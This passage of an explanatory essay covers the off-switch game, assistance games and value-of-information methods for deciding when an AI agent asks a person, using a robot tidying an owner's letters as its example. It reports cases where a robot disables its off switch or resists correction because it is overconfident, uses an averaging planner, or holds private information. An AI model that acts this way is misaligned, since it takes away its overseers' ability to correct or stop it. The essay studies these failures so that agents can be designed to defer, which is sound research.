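2. Announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational person who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(*U*, 0), and its advantage over the robot's next best option is

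Δ = min(average of max(*U*, 0), average of max(−*U*, 0)).

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. With the letters, and no penalty for asking, the two averages are 6 and 8, so waiting is better by 6, the smaller of the two.

The proof relies on the same inequality that makes PIMC overconfident. In the off-switch game, though, the higher value, which assumes that the chooser knows which world is real, is correct because the person who makes the final choice does know.

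The robot has a reason to wait only if it expects the person's decision to carry information about *U*; uncertainty alone isn't enough. Suppose the owner decides about the letters by tossing a coin. The robot is as unsure as before, but waiting is now worth −1, so it does better to leave the letters alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch of this kind to a lightning strike, which can turn the robot off but gives no information about whether the action was good.

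### A planner that expects to find out anyway

An averaging planner would pass the off-switch test as it stands. It would score acting at −2, switching off at 0 and waiting at 6, so it would wait. It gets this right because waiting for the person is the only way to put off the decision, much as listening was in the original tiger problem.

A fourth option is to disable the switch, do something harmless for a while, and decide later. This option provides no information, so it is worth 0, but the planner scores it at 6. If consulting the person carries any penalty and disabling the switch doesn't, the planner disables the switch. It would do this even without any drive to preserve itself, because it expects to learn the answer without the person's help.

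Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limitation of their model, which is that the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on where else it can get information. An averaging planner always acts as if it has another source, even when the person is the only one.

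*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent unsure of what people want might still not defer to them. It might not value learning, which is true of an averaging planner, or it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

### When the reason to defer disappears

Even a planner that values information correctly has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If the robot is 99% sure that the owner wants the letters gone, throwing them away is worth 9.7 and asking the owner first, with no penalty, is worth 9.9. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the robot should ask only while it is less than 95% sure.

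That is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. If the true chance is still 60%, the robot expects 9.7 but gets −2 on average. *The Veto Variable* attributes a general form of this objection to Ryan Carey, who argued that a robot with wrong assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent such resistance.

The person also has to be reasonably good at deciding. Suppose the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer, but asking has no other downside. A robot that is 60% sure should still defer as long as the owner is wrong less than about 43% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only if the owner is wrong less than 2% of the time. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

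For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. Its slope, π′, measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to *U*. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

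In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, not when it was as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that is unsure about everything seldom knows which action to propose.

A person may also be rational but poorly informed. Suppose the robot has found that the letters have mould, which will spread to the owner's books, but it can't explain this. The owner would say "keep them" and regret it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* analyses cases where the person and the assistant each have private information, and finds that even an ideal assistant to a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids being switched off. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant defer less often, even though the exchange never lowers their expected payoff.

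Sometimes people are still learning which options they like, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies this case. In its simulations, an assistant that treated people's early choices as settled preferences could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

### Learning while helping

The off-switch game is a small example of an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a reward but only the person knows what it is. In one example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* (2018), a person wants to cook a particular recipe but can't tell the robot which one. At each step, each of them may prepare one ingredient. The robot can watch what the person prepares and start helping before it is certain of the recipe. If the robot has a fixed model of how the person behaves, its problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal.

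The usual alternative is *reward learning*, in which the machine first works out what the person wants and then acts on the result. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), citing work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explains that an assistant learns and acts at the same time, so it can focus on the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

A tidying robot that first learned what its owner wanted might ask about letters, magazines and photographs before it started, and then never ask again. An assistant could start dusting, find that there are no magazines, and ask only about the letters. If the owner were due back before the recycling collection, it could also put the letters in a box and wait. An averaging planner would delay too, but it would do so even if the owner weren't coming back.

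Reward learning has two practical advantages over assistance games. Engineers can inspect what the machine has learned before it acts, and assistance games are much harder to solve. For language models, the most familiar form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that assistance games avoid some of this method's drawbacks, including an incentive to deceive the user. But a language model doesn't necessarily contain explicit probabilities for what its user wants, so the results about deference don't automatically apply to it.

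### A robot arm that helps before it knows the goal

The averaging shortcut has worked well in at least one kind of assistance. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot arm that helps a user pick up an object without being told which one. The system estimates how likely the user is to want each object, works out how good each movement would be if that object were the goal, and averages the results using those probabilities. When all the objects are in front of the hand, moving forward helps reach any of them, so the arm starts moving before it knows which one the user wants.

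Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They did this once with the averaging system and once with a more common design, which predicts the single object the person most likely wants and gives more help as confidence in that prediction rises. With the averaging system, they finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

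Users rated whether they would want to use each system on a seven-point scale, and the mean was 4.1 for the averaging system and 4.9 for the common design. When they compared the two directly, with 1 meaning a preference for the common design and 7 for averaging, the mean was 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant in so small a group. Several comments were about control, and one user disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own.

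The shortcut suits this task because users steer all the time, and their movements reveal the goal without the arm asking. As in the cloud-server problem, the planner gets this information whatever it does. Javdani and colleagues also thought it an advantage that the system never asks, since frequent questions would probably annoy users. Mistakes were also easy to undo. The arm could drift a few centimetres towards the wrong object and come back, and the user, not the arm, pressed the button to close the hand.

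The study compared two kinds of assistance but didn't include a planner that accounts for the value of information, so it can't measure how much performance the shortcut loses. Its main assumption could also become less accurate as users gain practice. Some of the users who liked the system let the arm do most of the moving and touched the joysticks only to correct it, which gave the system less evidence about their goal. The researchers guarded against a related problem by inferring the goal only from the user's movements. If the system had also counted the arm's movements as evidence, it would have reinforced its existing estimate of the goal.

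### When a person can't correct the robot

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which the shortcut is exactly right, and shows how a robot can still fail in these games if it misreads the person. In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third before the robot places the last. The third block must go at the side for shape A, but can go either at the side or on top for shape B.

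Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out only 25% sure of that. The robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone and choose at random between equally good moves. When the person puts a block at the side, the robot reasons that this was certain under A and had a 50% chance under B. If *b* is its initial belief in A, its new belief is

2*b* / (1 + *b*),

which is 40%. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it completes B. Putting the block on top would have led to B as well. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, nothing the person can do will get them shape A.

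Now suppose the robot expects the person to choose moves that make the goal clear. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that move rules out A. If the person puts the block at the side instead, the robot can infer that the goal is A. Either way, the robot is certain of the goal after one move. An averaging planner assumes it will know the goal by the next step. That assumption is true here, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that planning this way is optimal in this class of games.

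The robot can now make a different mistake. If someone who wants B casually puts a block at the side, they will get A. But for each shape, the person has a move that leads to it, whatever the robot believed at the start, so they can at least learn how to get what they want.

### Agents that calculate whether to ask

The clarification benchmarks described earlier mostly tested whether language models ask about missing facts. Two teams in 2026 instead had models calculate whether a question about the user's wishes was worth asking.

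In the method of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and suggests several questions. For each question, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. The question's value is

Σ P(answer) · [best expected payoff after that answer] − [best expected payoff now].

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping with vague requests, and choosing a flight for a user after seeing five of their past choices. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

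One of those alternatives was to ask until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. The letters show why no single threshold suits every task. When a mistake loses 20, the robot should ask if it is less than 95% sure. If a mistake lost 200, it should ask if it is less than 99.5% sure, and if a mistake lost only 2, it should ask only if it is less than 50% sure.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar calculation for a simulated household robot that cooks for people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the robot satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it hadn't met. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six points worse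 than the new method, so asking more questions didn't guarantee better results.

Their method also accounts for the user correcting a mistake afterwards. Suppose the owner of the letters is staying at home and can take them back out of the bin, so that a wrong guess loses 2 instead of 20. Throwing them away is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly more than the 5 from asking. But a planner that counts on a correction nobody will make repeats the original error. If the owner misses the mistake more than about 3% of the time, and the letters are then lost, asking is better again.

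In a question-answering test where users could correct wrong answers, the method asked fewer questions and needed the fewest clarifications of any method, counting corrections. Extra reasoning didn't produce the same adjustment in an ordinary agent. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above low, it asked for very few clarifications and its answers improved little. They suggest that the model spent the extra effort composing an answer instead of checking whether it needed more information.

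These results come largely from simulated users, played by language models in the question-answering test. Both methods look only one question ahead, like the Battleship program described earlier. The probabilities also come from the language model, so an overconfident model will still ask too few questions.

A real user may not be available when the agent has a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for the answer itself, send a request to a busy person, or wait. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so the best plan is to search up to a certain number of times and then send the request. The larger the penalty for interrupting, the longer the agent should search first. When the penalty is small enough, the agent's best plan can be to send the request immediately and keep searching until the person is free.

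The agent shouldn't take irreversible steps in the meantime. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing a decision to a person is most useful before the agent commits, and may become less useful as side effects build up. For example, the owner's opinion of the letters is worth 6 points before the recycling is collected and nothing afterward.
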